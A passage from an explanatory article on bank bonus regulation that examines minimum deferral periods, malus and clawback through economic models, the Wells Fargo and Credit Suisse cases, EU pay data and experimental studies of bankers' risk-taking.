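| None | 1,649 | 2,117 | 468 |
| 3 years | 1,745 | 2,117 | 372 |
| 4 years | 1,859 | 2,289 | 430 |
| 5 years | 1,996 | 2,494 | 498 |
| 7 years | 2,358 | 3,038 | 679 |

A three-year minimum raises the cost of moderate care but not of high care, because the high-care contract already paid after three years. The extra cost of high care over moderate care falls by about a fifth, so the shareholders are more likely to choose high care. It is still a better deal under a four-year minimum than without any rule, but a worse one from five years on. The exact turning point depends on these invented numbers, but Hoffmann and colleagues prove that there is always a point beyond which a longer minimum lowers care. This happens because more care takes a bigger bonus, which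 costs more to delay.

They also prove that a moderate minimum deferral period reliably raises care if the manager has good outside options. When competing offers determine how much the pay package must be worth, the bank can get more care only by waiting for better evidence before paying, so contracts that produce more care always pay later. A minimum slightly longer than current practice therefore rules out only contracts that produce less care.

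When outside options are poor, the effect of a minimum deferral period on care depends on how the evidence arrives. With a constant failure rate, the best payment date is 1/Δr for every level of effort. A minimum slightly longer than this has no effect on care, but a much longer one reduces it. If moderate care costs £500,000 and high care costs £1 million when pay is deferred for four years, a seven-year minimum raises both costs by 21%, so moving from moderate to high care costs £605,000 instead of £500,000.

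Hoffmann and colleagues also consider cases where the failure rate changes over time. Even a small extra delay lowers effort if the effect of care on the failure rate fades with time, while a small extra delay raises effort if that effect grows. A regulator would have to know which case applies to each kind of job.

The 2015 model adds a second task, winning deals, which the bank can observe immediately. A bank may pay for deals upfront, whether or not they turn out well. If a regulator forces the bank to defer this pay, the bank might as well make it depend on how the deals turn out, which makes it cheaper to get employees to take more care. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that mandatory deferral helps where banks give strong incentives to win business and backfires where those incentives are weak. This would favour applying mandatory deferral to people who bring in risky loans over people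 who only screen them.

### Why clawback adds little in the model

Adding a clawback requirement for bonuses changes nothing in the 2022 model. Even without the requirement, a bank that has to wait until year four to pay will use the extra evidence and pay only if it has survived until then, because this gives the strongest incentive for the money.

The gap is in base pay, which the manager keeps whatever happens. In the last example with good outside options, a bank that wants only moderate care under a three-year minimum pays £333,000 of the £1 million as salary. If the regulator made salary conditional on survival too, the whole package would depend on the bank surviving until year three, and a package worth £1 million on those terms automatically produces high care. If the bank offered less, the manager would leave. So extending clawback to base pay in effect sets a minimum level of care,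 but only for managers with good outside options. Hoffmann and colleagues note that British regulators were considering this around 2015.

This result covers only malus. Hoffmann and colleagues set aside true clawback, partly because it is hard to enforce and partly because the impatient manager in their model has already spent the money. So we can't use the result to judge whether the seven years of clawback in the British rules are useful.

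In the model, when managers have good outside options, shareholders respond to a moderate minimum deferral period by paying for more care, without raising salaries. If a bank raises upfront salaries in response to the rule, the required period is therefore probably too long. The Prudential Regulation Authority cites research suggesting that longer deferral moved British bankers' pay towards salaries.

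The effectiveness of a deferral rule also depends on the bank's capital, the part of its funding that shareholders would lose in a failure. In the model, a deferral rule alone can produce the best achievable outcome only if capital requirements are above a certain level and the manager's outside option is good enough. Below that level, shareholders want so much risk that the deferral needed would be long enough to backfire. Otherwise, capital and deferral requirements are partial substitutes, so a regulator that requires less capital should require a longer deferral.

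### Objections to the model

The strongest assumptions are that the manager acts once, affects the survival of the whole bank and cares only about the average value of future pay, and that the only evidence to arrive is whether the bank has failed.

At the London School of Economics in 2019, the economist Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden discussed an earlier draft by Hoffmann and colleagues. He called it an excellent paper but objected that it is about effort, while the debate over bankers' pay is mostly about risk-taking. He also found it odd to pay a bonus merely because the bank still exists, and thought that money might belong in ordinary pay.

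In the published version, Hoffmann and colleagues reply that their argument still works if the manager chooses both the average return and the risk. Each combination of return and risk still has a cheapest payout date, and a minimum deferral still makes combinations with early dates more expensive. That is a fair answer for moderate deferral, but the result that very long deferral backfires depends on care requiring effort from the manager. A trader who declines a gamble gives up a possible bonus but doesn't necessarily work any harder, so it is less clear that a very long deferral would make this trader more reckless.

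Von Thadden also asked how anyone would know Δr, since a manager's impatience is private. This is a serious problem in using the formula, because managers would have a reason to exaggerate their impatience if it got them paid sooner. If Δr is zero, the formula gives an infinite wait. A patient manager loses nothing by waiting, so the bank might as well hold the bonus until all the evidence is in.

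*Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021), a more general theory of deferred pay, includes the wish for a steady income, as well as impatience, as a reason managers may dislike delay. In the working-paper version, a manager who doesn't mind risk is paid on at most two dates, while one who dislikes it is paid on more. Paying on more dates is closer to the yearly instalments in real bonus plans, and Hoffmann and colleagues say it doesn't change the direction of their results on regulation.

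Regulation can also change the manager's outside option. If the best alternative is a job at another bank under the same rules, a longer minimum deferral period makes that job less attractive too, so the first bank doesn't have to offer as much. Traders can often go to hedge funds, which the rules don't cover, while an executive in traditional private banking may have few alternatives outside regulated banks. The case for moderate deferral is therefore probably more reliable for traders.

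Von Thadden's most general complaint was that the theory predicts very little without strong assumptions. He asked whether it implied that regulators should leave incentive pay alone. Hoffmann and colleagues don't go that far, but they conclude that a single rule for traders, managers and chief executives will backfire for at least some of them. British regulators still set a single four-year minimum in 2025, partly to keep the rules simple. Banks can choose longer periods for particular jobs.

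### How long problems take to surface

British regulators chose four years by looking at how long bad decisions took to come to light, not by using this model. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 70% of the adverse outcomes of risk-taking in recent years tended to emerge within four years of the decision, but fewer than half emerged within three.

The gap between those two figures is a good argument against stopping at three years. At least a fifth of the outcomes came to light in the fourth year. One respondent to the consultation supplied data in which many adverse events emerged within three years, but the data came from a selected set of firms.

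The regulators' figures can be applied to the model in a rough calculation, assuming that bad outcomes are rare and that care affects how often they happen but not how long they stay hidden. Informativeness is then roughly proportional to the share of bad outcomes that have come to light. Waiting from year three to year four raises this share from under 50% to 70%, a relative increase of at least 40%. With Δr = 0.25, a year's delay adds 28% to the cost of impatience, so the fourth year is worth waiting for. A fifth year would be worth it only if the share reached about 90% by the end of that year.

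This gives the date that costs the bank least, which may be too early for the public. The regulators' figures for years three and four also don't show how much would emerge in year five. The Prudential Regulation Authority had already used the 70% figure in 2024, when it proposed five years for senior managers, so the regulators can't have based their decision on that figure alone.

The analysis is also internal, and it could make the delays look shorter than they are, because any count of discovered outcomes leaves out those not yet found. Suppose problems take six years to surface on average, with the same chance of discovery each year, so that 49% surface within four years. If a regulator counts the known problems from the past ten years of decisions, 78% of them will have surfaced within four years, because many of the slower problems from recent years are still hidden. Counting every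 problem discovered in a given period, however old the decision behind it, would largely remove this bias.

Problems that never come to light are missing either way, so the true share is lower at every date. This doesn't change the best payout date in the rough calculation, which depends only on how fast the share grows. Problems that take a long time to surface do change it, because they make later years more informative than the data suggest.

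The comparison with the model also makes the British rules look somewhat better than they are. In the model, the manager waits until the final date for the whole bonus. Under the new rules, the deferred part can vest in four equal yearly instalments, for an average wait of two and a half years. That wait begins a little after the decision, because the bank awards the bonus once the year is over, but by the fourth year after the award the bank can cancel only the last instalment.

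## How often banks have taken pay back

Deferring a bonus can make a banker more careful only if the banker thinks the bank might cancel it. Most regulators now require banks to have this power, known as malus. In 2014, 80% of the jurisdictions that reported to the Financial Stability Board required it, according to a blog post by Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017), economists at the Bank of England and Warwick Business School. Figures on how often banks take back pay are less complete, and the best cover only malus, not clawback.

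### How much deferred pay banks cancel

The European Banking Authority (EBA) surveys pay at large banks in the European Union. According to its *Remuneration Benchmarking and High Earners Report (Data as of End-2020)*, 48 banks cut the deferred pay of their material risk takers in 2019, and 78 of the 131 banks sampled did so in 2020. An earlier EBA report has the figures for 2010 to 2012.

| Year | Banks that cut earlier awards | Total cut (€ million) | Cut as a share of one year's variable pay |
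|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 4 | 114 | 1.5% |
| 2011 | 10 | 1,308 | 17.2% |
| 2012 | 15 | 146 | 2.2% |
| 2019 | 48 | 22 | 0.6% |
| 2020 | 78 | 286 | 8.3% |

(The last column compares each year's cuts with the bonuses awarded the year before, or in the same year for 2010 and 2019. The sample of banks also changed over time, so small differences mean little.)

Many more banks now cut some deferred pay, but most of the money comes from a few large cuts. In 2011, only three banking groups cancelled more than 20% of variable pay, and one of them cancelled up to 65% in some business lines. The EBA attributes most of the jump in 2020 to one large bank. About 70% of that year's total came from investment bankers' pay.

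The cuts amounted to 0.5% of all outstanding deferred pay in 2019 and 6.6% in 2020. The manager with a £1 million bonus has £468,000 deferred under the new British rules and gets a quarter of it each year. The manager would lose about £6,000 of the bonus on average if the 2019 rate applied every year, and about £77,000 if the 2020 rate did.

An average of £6,000 per banker is a small threat, but it doesn't show how much a careless banker can expect to lose. Banks would also rarely cancel pay if the threat prevented most misconduct. The European Commission's *Assessment of the remuneration rules under Directive 2013/36/EU* (2016) found that banks made little use of malus and clawback, but that having these powers had some deterrent effect. It also noted that the effect of pay rules on individual behaviour is very hard to measure. The low figures could therefore mean either that the threat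 works or that nobody takes it seriously.

British banks cancelled £290 million through malus in 2014, according to Tanaka and Thanassoulis. They give no comparable total for clawback and describe its use up to 2017 as rare.

### Wells Fargo and JPMorgan

In the best-known American case, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales goals opened more than 2 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers may not have authorised. By October 2016, the board had taken $60 million from two top executives for failing to oversee those employees (Fortune, 2016). This is often called a clawback, although most of the money had never been paid out.

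Of this, $41 million was unvested pay belonging to John Stumpf, the chairman and chief executive, so taking it was malus in the terms used here. The sum was 25% of the stock awards he had received in 35 years at the bank. He also had to give up his pay and bonus for 2016 while the board investigated. Wells Fargo could take so much quickly because Stumpf still had a large amount of unvested pay, which a long-serving chief executive is more likely to have than a branch manager.

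JPMorgan Chase recovered more than $100 million from people linked to the 2012 "London Whale" trading losses, according to Tanaka and Thanassoulis. They don't separate repaid money from cancelled awards, so the case doesn't show that a bank can recover that much by clawback alone.

### Credit Suisse

At Credit Suisse, the government made the cuts without trying to find out who was at fault. Confidence in the bank collapsed in March 2023, and its larger competitor UBS took it over with state support. The support included a guarantee against up to 9 billion francs of losses and emergency loans that reached 168 billion francs, which the bank later repaid in full.

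Swiss law provides for limits on bonuses at a systemically important bank that receives state aid. In April, the Swiss cabinet decided to cancel or reduce all outstanding bonuses for the top three levels of management (Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council makes decisions on variable remuneration at Credit Suisse and UBS* (2023)). The finance ministry issued the order in May (Swiss Federal Department of Finance's *FDF orders measures on remuneration at CS and UBS* (2023)). It affected about 1,000 people, cancelling all outstanding bonuses for the executive board and cutting them by half for the next level of management and by a quarter for the third.

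The Swiss government expected to cancel 50 to 60 million francs of bonuses from the years up to 2022, plus part of those for 2023. Credit Suisse employees had already lost more than 2 billion francs, around 40 times as much, because the bank's share price had fallen. Their deferred pay had been worth 2.76 billion francs when the bank awarded it and was worth 635 million by the time of the decision. Nobody had to decide on that loss or defend it in court. But it affected careful and careless employees alike, and the prospect of it had not kept the bank out of trouble.

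Credit Suisse also had 360 million francs of awards linked to its riskiest bonds, according to The Swiss Times' *CS employees sue for revoked bonuses*. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, ordered the bank to write off the bonds on the day of the takeover. Credit Suisse argued that the order didn't cover the awards, and FINMA overruled it three days later. An administrative court has since revoked the bond write-off, and UBS is appealing.

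#### The managers' lawsuit

Twelve managers, none of them from the executive board, challenged the government's bonus cuts in a test case and won the first round in March 2025. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023* (2025), the bonuses were contractual claims that the constitution protects as property, so the government needed a clear legal basis to cancel them. The law allowed measures "for the duration" of the state aid, which had ended by August 2023. The court concluded that the government could delay the bonuses but not cancel them for good.

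The finance ministry and UBS had argued that senior managers were responsible for the bank's strategy and its failure. The court held that their responsibility was legally irrelevant because the law did not treat the cuts as a punishment. It added that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve had caused excessive risks.

The Federal Supreme Court kept the payments frozen during the appeal, as Bluewin's *Federal Court halts bonus payments to former CS managers* reported. It then reversed the judgment in a ruling dated 16 September 2026 and released on 15 October. The court read "for the duration" as limiting when the government may order cuts, not how long the cuts last. The government's explanation of the law to parliament had also mentioned outright cancellation, according to cash.ch's *Bundesgericht bestätigt Streichung von Boni für frühere CS-Kader*.

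In a ruling that cannot be appealed, the Supreme Court agreed that the cuts were preventive rather than punitive, and noted that the managers' pay plans included a warning about possible cancellations. It also considered the cuts proportionate. Those affected lost 68,000 francs on average, about 5% of the cash pay they kept from their last year at the bank. If the government had merely postponed the bonuses, employees would still have profited from the rescue later, which the court said "creates perverse incentives" (Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court*).

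It took more than three years to settle who owned the unpaid bonuses. The cuts were also tiny compared with the bonuses Credit Suisse had already paid. In the ten years before its collapse, the bank paid 32 billion francs in bonuses while losing 3.2 billion overall, according to Blick's *Keller-Sutter durfte CS-Bankern die Boni streichen*. In April 2023 the government told Credit Suisse to examine whether it could recover any bonuses already paid, but the order the managers contested covered only unpaid ones.

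### Why clawback is harder than malus

The Credit Suisse managers had to sue and do without the money while their case was in the courts. Under clawback, the bank would have had to sue each of them, and they could have spent the money in the meantime. A bank might reasonably decide that a small claim isn't worth the legal costs.

The bank also needs a contract that clearly allows it to reclaim the money. If a court can treat an unpaid bonus as protected property, a banker has at least as good an argument for keeping one already paid. The warnings in the Credit Suisse pay plans helped the government's case. A bank that adds a clawback clause only after paying a bonus will find it much harder to argue that the employee accepted the risk.

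The next obstacle is proof of responsibility, because bad results alone don't justify clawback under the British rules. Large decisions pass through several people and committees, so it can be hard to tell who was responsible for a failure. Even after the collapse of Credit Suisse, the lower court found no proof that any of the twelve managers was at fault.

Tax also makes repayment harder. Suppose a British manager receives a £100,000 award and keeps £55,000 after paying 45% income tax. If the bank later demands the full £100,000, the manager must find the other £45,000 elsewhere unless the tax authority refunds it. If the bank claims only £55,000, it recovers little more than half of what it paid. Malus avoids this problem if tax falls due only when the award vests or pays out.

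Both powers get weaker when the employee leaves. A bank can hold back the next bonus of someone who still works there, which is often simpler than asking for an old one back. Someone who joins a competitor has no next bonus to hold back and has usually forfeited any unvested awards, so the bank has nothing left to cancel through malus.

If a trader's new employer has replaced the awards the trader lost by leaving, the old bank can send the new employer a reduction notice under the British rules. But a hedge fund outside those rules can compensate the trader for the lost awards and ignore what the old bank later discovers. The old bank can then only try to claw back what it paid before the trader left, which is the hardest money to recover.

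### Whether clawback can make bankers take more risk

Even a bank that can easily recover pay may do it for the wrong reasons. *Fixing bankers' pay*, a blog post by Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2015), argues that banks should punish poor risk management rather than poor results. If bankers expect to lose pay whenever a risk turns out badly, they will be too cautious when the expected loss of pay is large and not cautious enough when it is small. A 2015 news report based on the post, City AM's *Bank of England*, made the less careful claim that badly designed clawback can encourage risk-taking.

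Suppose a manager can choose a safe project that earns £10 million, or a risky one that earns £16 million in its first year but may lose £30 million later. The bank pays a bonus of 1% of first-year profit, so the manager gets £100,000 for the safe project and £160,000 for the risky one. If the chance of the later loss is 10%, the risky project is worth £13 million on average and the manager should choose it. If the chance is 40%, it is worth only £4 million and the manager should choose the safe project.

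Now suppose the bank reclaims a fixed amount whenever the loss occurs, regardless of fault. The table shows the manager's average pay from the risky project. The manager will choose that project if the average is more than £100,000.

| Amount reclaimed after a loss | Average pay if the chance of loss is 10% | Average pay if the chance of loss is 40% | Risks the manager takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £160,000 | £160,000 | Both |
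| £80,000 (half the bonus) | £152,000 | £128,000 | Both |
| £160,000 (the whole bonus) | £144,000 | £96,000 | Only the good one |
| £800,000 (five such bonuses) | £80,000 | −£160,000 | Neither |

Any amount between £150,000 and £600,000 leads to the right choice in both cases. The manager would take the bad risk if the amount were smaller and turn down the good one if it were larger. Real bankers would probably become too cautious at some amount below £600,000, because most people mind losing a large sum more than this calculation assumes.

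The example supports Tanaka and Thanassoulis but not the newspaper's version of their argument. A clawback that is too small doesn't stop the manager from taking the bad risk, but the manager would have taken it without any clawback too. Warwick Business School's press release on the same research, *Study finds clawback could make banks too risk averse*, had the opposite emphasis from the newspaper's.

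If the bank punishes only poor risk management, the exact penalty matters less. A manager who took the good risk and was unlucky loses nothing, so any penalty above £150,000 works, provided the bank can tell the two cases apart. If it wrongly clears half of the managers who took the bad risk and lost, the penalty has to be at least £300,000. That is nearly twice the bonus, so even reclaiming the whole bonus would not deter managers from taking the bad risk.

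Tanaka and Thanassoulis recognise that decisions are hard to judge several years later. They want banks to record who took each important decision, and to keep the models and analyses behind it for several years. They also want bankers to know in advance what standard the bank will judge them by. If a bank can't do this, they think it should use clawback more sparingly. The records would also help with the problem of proof, but banks have to make them before anything goes wrong.

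### How shareholders can undo a clawback

The 2017 post describes a different problem, which arises even when the trigger works. Like Hoffmann and colleagues, Tanaka and Thanassoulis assume that shareholders of a too-big-to-fail bank want more risk than is good for the public. The shareholders can change the bonus so that the manager takes the risk anyway.

The bad risk in the example has a 40% chance of a £30 million loss. If the shareholders would bear only £5 million of that loss, the project is worth £14 million to them on average, compared with £10 million for the safe one. A clawback of the whole bonus stops the manager from choosing the bad risk, because the average bonus from it is then £96,000, compared with £100,000 from the safe project.

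The shareholders can get around this by paying the manager nothing for a profit of £10 million and about £167,000 for a profit of £16 million. The manager then gets nothing from the safe project and an average of £100,000 after clawback from the risky one, and so chooses the risky one. The shareholders pay the manager no more on average than they would have for the safe project. They gain £4 million, and the public loses an average of £10 million.

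Shareholders can offset a bigger penalty by raising the reward for high profits further, and Tanaka and Thanassoulis show that they can always do so without increasing the manager's average pay. The bank can also get around a cap on bonuses by reserving the maximum bonus for very high returns. In the first version of their paper, Thanassoulis and Tanaka were more hopeful, concluding that malus and clawback could lead managers to make better choices about risk.

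This is a theoretical result, and the post gives no evidence that banks have redesigned bonuses to defeat clawback. But the method would be easy to use and hard to detect, because ordinary share options already pay much more for very good results than for moderate ones. A regulator that checks only whether contracts contain a clawback clause would miss it.

Tanaka and Thanassoulis would limit how steeply pay can rise with the bank's value, for example by restricting share options. They doubt that such a rule could be free of loopholes, because a bank that can't offer a steep bonus can still promote the managers with the highest earnings and dismiss those who miss a demanding target.

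## Whether the rules reduced risk-taking

Regulators introduced deferral mainly to prevent large, rare losses, which are hard to study. Suppose deferral cuts a bank's chance of a disaster from 2% a year to 1.5%, which would be a considerable success. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 11,000 bank-years of data with deferral and as many without it. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) reports that only around 30 British banks had to follow the full pay rules in the 2010s. With that many banks, Britain would need more than 350 years to produce the data with deferral.

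Researchers therefore study things that change faster, such as share prices, pay packages and the choices of volunteers in laboratory experiments. These are indirect signs of whether bankers avoid disasters. Regulators also introduced most of the rules in bundles, so it is hard to tell what deferral did by itself.

### British banks after the 2010 code

The British pay code of 2010 introduced deferral and payment in shares at the same time. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, compared British banks with other British companies before and after the code. They measured how much each firm contributed to systemic risk, the danger that many firms get into trouble together, and how sensitive each firm was to it. Both measures rose after 2010, but less for banks than for other companies, which is in line with what the regulators wanted.

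Retailers and engineering companies are a poor comparison for banks in 2010, however, because they had not recently been through a banking collapse and did not face the new capital requirements that regulators were imposing on banks at about the same time. Foreign banks are a better comparison. According to De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2026), in *Deregulating Banker Pay*, the effect that Kleymenova and Tuna found does not hold when British banks are compared with EU or American ones.

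Finding no effect relative to EU banks is weak evidence that the rules failed to reduce risk-taking, because the EU adopted similar pay rules at almost the same time and they may have worked equally well there. The comparison with American banks is stronger evidence, although many of those banks deferred executive bonuses voluntarily.

Kleymenova and Tuna also found that chief executives of British banks left voluntarily more often than those of other British companies. They treat this as a possible unintended consequence of the code. These departures could also weaken the code, because a bank has less power over people who have left.

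### Chief executives' pay in 36 countries

Cerasi, Deininger and colleagues (2018) made a wider comparison in *How Post-crisis Regulation Has Affected Bank CEO Compensation*, using 173 banks in 36 countries from 2006 to 2014. The Financial Stability Board's pay principles, which they treat as taking effect in 2011, covered about 74% of the banks. The rest served as the comparison group.

The study tracks variable pay as a share of the chief executive's total pay. Before 2011, a commercial bank whose return on equity was 10 percentage points higher gave its chief executive a variable share about 6 points higher. After 2011, this link to short-term profit weakened at the affected banks. Their chief executives' variable share also became more sensitive to risk, with lower shares at banks whose share prices were more volatile. The changes were larger at investment banks and at banks without a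 chief risk officer before the reform.

This is evidence that the principles changed pay. A chief executive who gets a smaller bonus at a volatile bank has a reason to make the bank less volatile, but Cerasi and colleagues don't test whether that happened. Their data also record pay in the year when the bank awards it, so a bonus that vests over five years looks the same as one paid at once, and a bonus that the bank later cancels still counts in full. The study therefore mainly supports the principle that banks should adjust bonuses for risk before awarding them, and doesn't show whether holding the bonus back afterwards made any difference.

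Some American evidence is more directly about timing. De Angelis and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Kolasinski and Yang of financial institutions before and during the crisis. Institutions whose chief executives could cash out their shares and options sooner had more exposure to subprime mortgages, a higher chance of financial distress and lower risk-adjusted returns. This fits the account of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, whose executives had old awards vesting every year. But boards choose when awards vest, and a board that wants more risk may also choose faster vesting, so the early payouts may not have caused the losses.

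### A simulation of deferral before the crisis

Another approach is to ask what a deferral rule would have done if it had existed before 2007. Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan built a model of a chief executive's bonus and fitted it to pay data from 78 large American banks for 2004–2006. They summarise the results in the World Economic Forum's *Which type of banker bonus regulation reduces risk-taking the most?*

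In the model, a bonus works like a series of call options on the bank's profits, each of which pays out only if profits end up above a set level. The chief executive shares in good years and loses nothing in bad ones, so more volatile profits make the bonus more valuable. Deferral makes the bonus depend on results over a longer period, so bad years can offset good ones.

Deferral had no material effect on risk-taking at a bank that already paid its bonuses once a year. A likely reason is that the banks' profits were so steady in 2004–2006 that adding a second year to the bonus calculation rarely brought in a loss. Capping the bonus reduced risk much more. For an average bank, the cap had the same effect on risk as cutting leverage from 25 to 20, which means having £5 of shareholders' money for every £100 of assets instead of £4.

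The model treats EU deferral as a move from a one-year to a two-year performance period. This is reasonable for the older rules, because if a bank pays half of a bonus at once and the rest in equal parts over three years, the average delay is one year. Under the new British rules, the average delay for the manager with a £1 million bonus is 1.2 years, so the result may be more relevant to Britain today than it was under the seven-year rule.

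Jokivuolle, Keppo and Yuan then replaced the ordinary ups and downs in banks' profits with steady profits and a small chance of a catastrophic loss, like the trader's hidden 5% risk. Deferral now reduced risk-taking, though still less than a cap did.

The result for the cap needs more caution because the model limits the size of the bonus, while the European cap limits only the ratio of bonus to fixed pay, which a bank can meet by raising salaries. The simulation also assumes that each chief executive had already chosen the level of risk that suited them best, and infers from this how much of a drawback risk was for them. If some of them misjudged the risk, as Fahlenbrach and Stulz think, the simulated response to any pay rule could be wrong.

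### Laboratory experiments on malus

Experimenters can assign bonus schemes at random and change one term at a time, which regulators have not been able to do. Harris, Mercieca and colleagues tested malus and a bonus cap this way in *How do bonus cap and malus affect risk and effort choice?* (2018), a study for the Bank of England.

Participants first chose how to invest an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. The experimenters then randomly assigned them to one of three groups and asked them to invest for an imaginary bank, with real cash bonuses. The first group got a bonus in proportion to any positive return. The second group got the same bonus, but with a cap. The third group, the malus group, got the proportional bonus only if the investment didn't fail in the next period.

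People with the plain proportional bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those in the cap and malus groups were less likely to choose high-risk investments. This is good evidence for the basic idea behind malus, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed in another important way.

Malus also did not reduce people's effort. In a separate task in Harris, Mercieca and colleagues' *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*, participants could do tedious arithmetic to reveal more investment options. About 7% of the malus group attempted no calculations, compared with 9% of the proportional group and nearly 20% of the cap group. A cap limits what a person can gain from finding a better investment, but malus does not.

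#### What a high target does to malus

The experimenters then paid the bonus only if the return met a high target. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

Suppose a safe investment always returns 5%. A risky one returns 12% half the time and nothing otherwise, and either way it has a 30% chance of failing in the next period. The investor receives a bonus of £10 for each percentage point of return.

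| Bonus scheme | Average bonus, safe investment | Average bonus, risky investment | Better choice for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | £50 | £60 | Risky |
| Proportional, with malus | £50 | £42 | Safe |
| Only for returns of 10% or more | £0 | £60 | Risky |
| Only for returns of 10% or more, with malus | £0 | £42 | Risky |

Malus changes the investor's choice when the safe investment also earns a bonus. With a 10% target, the safe investment earns no bonus, so the investor gives up no bonus by choosing the risky one. Stricter malus doesn't help, because it can only reduce the risky investment's bonus to zero, which is what the safe investment already earns. Even if the risky investment failed nine times out of ten, its average bonus would be £6.

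In theory, shareholders can undo a clawback in a similar way, by paying nothing for moderate profits and a lot for high ones. The experiment adds some evidence that people respond to such a contract as the theory predicts. A bank could undo a clawback this way without meaning to, since sales and profit targets are common in bonus plans.

Every participant did the task first without a target and then with one, so some of the general rise in risk-taking could have come from practice or boredom. Practice or boredom wouldn't explain why the gap between the groups shrank. The gap was no longer statistically significant, but a larger experiment might still have found a small benefit from malus.

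#### Beating colleagues

In 2020, Harris, Tanaka and Soane reported a second experiment, in which 253 participants took more risk when their bonus depended on their return relative to their peers' than when it depended only on their own return. Malus and the cap both reduced risk-taking when bonuses depended only on participants' own returns, but their effects were significantly weaker when bonuses depended on relative returns.

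Competition acts like a high target that depends on how well colleagues do. If several colleagues gamble, at least one of them will probably do well, so a careful investor is unlikely to come first. Banks often create such contests informally by ranking traders or promoting the top earners. Someone who expects to be promoted for coming first may not care much about a deferred bonus.

Even under competition, participants took less risk when they could get a bonus only if their team avoided a loss. The Financial Stability Board's 2009 standards have a similar term, under which staff can lose their unvested bonuses if their business line makes a loss. Such a term gives each team member a reason to watch the others, though it can seem unfair to the careful ones. The effect would probably be weaker in a real department of several hundred people than in a small experimental team, because each person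 has little influence over the result.

#### Deferral with students

Hartmann and Slapničar (2015), in *An experimental study of the effects of negative, capped and deferred bonuses*, gave 153 students an investment task over two periods. Deferring the bonus had no effect on how much risk they took in the first period, but it did affect how they responded in the second period to their earlier gains or losses.

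The students took more risk under the scheme in which a bonus could be negative. This does not show that clawback encourages risk-taking, because that scheme also had a wider range of possible bonuses than the alternative, so the penalty alone may not explain the result.

All of these experiments involve small sums and delays far shorter than four years, so they are better evidence about the threat of losing a bonus than about the effect of a long wait. They also leave out the people who write the contracts, although banks can respond to a rule just as bankers can.

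### How British banks responded to a longer wait

The best evidence on how banks respond comes from 2016, when British regulators extended the minimum deferral to five years for some material risk takers and seven for senior managers, but not for the rest. Sakalauskaite and Harris used confidential pay data that banks report to the Prudential Regulation Authority to compare the affected staff with colleagues at the same banks. The study covers six major banks, but they could follow people through the 2016 change at only five. They had complete records from 2014 to 2017 for 778 people, 298 of whom had their deferral extended.

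#### Pay rises for affected staff

After the change, the total pay of affected staff rose about 3% more than that of their colleagues, and nearly 4% more for those whose wait increased to five years. This is what we would expect if banks had to compensate people for both the longer wait and the added time their money was at risk.

The delay itself may cost less than this. Sakalauskaite and Harris calculate that if a bank defers half of a bonus, the longer wait costs about 1.75% of the bonus at a discount rate of 4% a year. (They describe the wait as increasing from three years to seven, but the arithmetic fits an increase to five.) Bonuses made up about half of total pay, so the loss is less than 1% of it.

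But bankers may be much more impatient than that. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrated their model with a market interest rate of 5% and an extra impatience of 25% a year. At those rates, extending deferral from three years to five would cost about 3% of total pay, which is close to the rise that Sakalauskaite and Harris measured. The comparison is rough because part of that rise may compensate bankers for the risk of malus.

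It is also unclear how much of the rise was due to deferral. Affected staff were more senior, and the data do not show who was promoted. The Senior Managers Regime, which made named individuals responsible for particular areas of a bank, began in the same year. It applied to staff with a seven-year wait but not to the larger group with a five-year wait, so it can't explain the rise in that larger group. The main estimate shows no significant extra rise for the seven-year group, though the extra rise becomes significant if the highest salaries are not trimmed.

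In one additional test, Sakalauskaite and Harris looked only at people known to have had three-year deferral in 2014, which avoided guessing the earlier terms of people with missing records. Pay rose 1% to 2% more for those who moved to five years than for those who stayed at three, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect may therefore be smaller than 3%.

#### Deferral above the minimum

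Before 2016, many banks deferred a larger share of each bonus than the law required. They reduced the extra share when the required deferral period became longer. The table shows the average share of a bonus that banks deferred beyond the legal minimum, for the 778 people with complete records.

| Change in 2016 | People | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait extended to five years | 267 | 3.8% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
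| Wait extended to seven years | 31 | 12.8% | 6.9% | 8.5% |
| Wait not extended | 480 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Sakalauskaite and Harris say that the extra deferral of affected staff nearly halved in 2016, but the reaction looks less lasting in the 2017 figures. From 2015 to 2017, the extra share deferred fell by 1.1 percentage points for the five-year group and by 1.9 points for people whose deferral period had not changed. Only the small group of senior managers still had a clearly larger fall. In their regressions, however, which use more people and control for pay levels, the fall is significantly larger for both affected groups.

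The legal minimum is also partly a guess. It was 40% for some people and 60% for others, and the data don't record which applied to whom. The study assumes 60% for anyone with more than 60% deferred and 40% for those below. If a bank cut someone's deferred share from 62% to 58%, their deferral above the assumed minimum would appear to rise from 2 to 18 percentage points.

The cut in extra deferral offset only a small part of the effect of the longer wait. The five-year group had 54% of their bonuses deferred in 2015 and 52% in 2016. If the bonuses vested in equal yearly parts, the average wait for the deferred part rose from two years to three, so the amount deferred multiplied by the average wait rose by 44%. For senior managers, this product more than doubled. If the threat of malus affects behaviour, the reform made that threat larger even after the banks had adjusted.

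Longer deferral didn't cause a shift from bonuses to salaries. The ratio of bonus to fixed pay fell by about 5 percentage points in 2016 for both affected and unaffected staff. This gives little support to the regulators' hope in 2025 that shorter deferral would move pay from salaries back into bonuses.

Sakalauskaite and Harris did not measure whether the affected bankers took less risk. They say this was too difficult because of other reforms, the lack of a suitable comparison group and the time that benefits may take to appear. The clearest study of a change in deferral therefore provides some evidence about its cost to banks but very little about its benefit.

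### Clawback and other ways to meet a target

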